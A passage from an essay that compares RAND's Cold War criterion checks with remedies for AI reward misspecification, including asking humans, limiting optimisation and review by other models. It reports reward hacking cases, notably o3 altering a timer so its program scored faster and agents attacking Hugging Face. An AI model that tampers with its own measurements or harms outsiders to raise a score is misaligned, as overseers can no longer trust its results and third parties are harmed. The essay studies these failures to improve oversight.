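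A machine that is uncertain about its objective can have a reason to consult people. Suppose a system managing deliveries estimates that a new route has a 70 per cent chance of earning the firm $10,000 and a 30 per cent chance of losing it $20,000. Adopting the route without asking has an expected gain of $1,000. If the system first asks a manager who knows the answer, the expected gain is $7,000, because the firm avoids the loss. Asking is therefore worth up to $6,000, but a system that is already certain would expect no gain from it. The method also depends on the manager knowing what the firm wants. Hitch's clients often did not know their own objectives, and a machine that learned from their behaviour would have had trouble finding a clear one too.

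Another remedy is to limit how hard a system optimizes. *Embedded Agency* points out that typical outputs avoid the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, and that optimizing too hard moves a system away from typical outputs. A system could therefore choose at random from the best-scoring 1 per cent of typical actions instead of taking the single best. If one typical action in a million is disastrous, the chance of choosing a disastrous one is at most one in 10,000, even if every disastrous action gets a high score. The system gives up some performance, and the risk adds up over many actions. Hitch made a similar choice when he preferred a bomber force that would do fairly well with or without overseas bases to one that would be excellent only with them.

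*Alignment via Generalization* suggests focusing less on fitting one fixed proxy and more on whether a system generalizes across all the requirements the proxy is meant to represent. McKean similarly advised considering reliability and the condition of the parts as well as delivery time, although he expected an analyst to work out the requirements.

Human review is the AI remedy most like RAND's, but reviewers can be wrong too. Hitch told Air Force audiences about the UNIVAC computer, which predicted American elections from early returns. In 1952 its prediction was right, but the experts disagreed with it so strongly that they suppressed it. In 1954 the computer was "grotesquely wrong" and the experts did reasonably well. Hitch concluded that people and machines should complement each other, and said RAND had tried combinations of the two that played war games better than either alone.

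The Air Force could take months to review a bomber study, but nobody can read everything that a busy AI agent does. A developer has to check a sample or use another model to look for problems, and that model's judgment is also a proxy.

### Which of RAND's checks would have worked

McKean's checks cover the value of resources elsewhere, spillovers, and consistency with higher aims. Hitch's example of the navy in harbour suggests also looking for an absurd option that scores well.

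| AI case | Most useful RAND check | Would it have caught the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Boat circling in a lagoon | Look for an absurd option that scores well | Yes, probably before training |
| Recommendations that damage a community | Spillovers | Yes, but it would not show how to measure the damage |
| Reward model that favours apologies | Consistency with higher aims | Only if someone noticed the pattern |
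| o3's altered timer | Look for an absurd option that scores well | Only if the analyst thought of tampering |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Spillovers | It would have shown that the score ignored outsiders, but not what the agents would do |
| Robot that looks for green doors | None | No, because the reward was correct |

OpenAI could have applied Hitch's check to the boat race by asking how many points a boat could get without finishing. A learned reward model is harder to check this way, because nobody can list everything it rewards. But a developer can use a program to search for the highest-scoring answers, then ask people to read them. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a reader would have seen immediately that a tornado is the wrong answer to a riddle about something that holds water.

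The altered timer is more like an inflated body count than like the navy in harbour. METR was right to want a faster program, but the timer no longer measured the program's speed. The criterion would have passed McKean's checks. Stockfisch's proposal for unannounced tests fits this case better, as long as the people who run them gain nothing from a good result. For example, a tester could time the finished program on a separate computer that the model cannot change.
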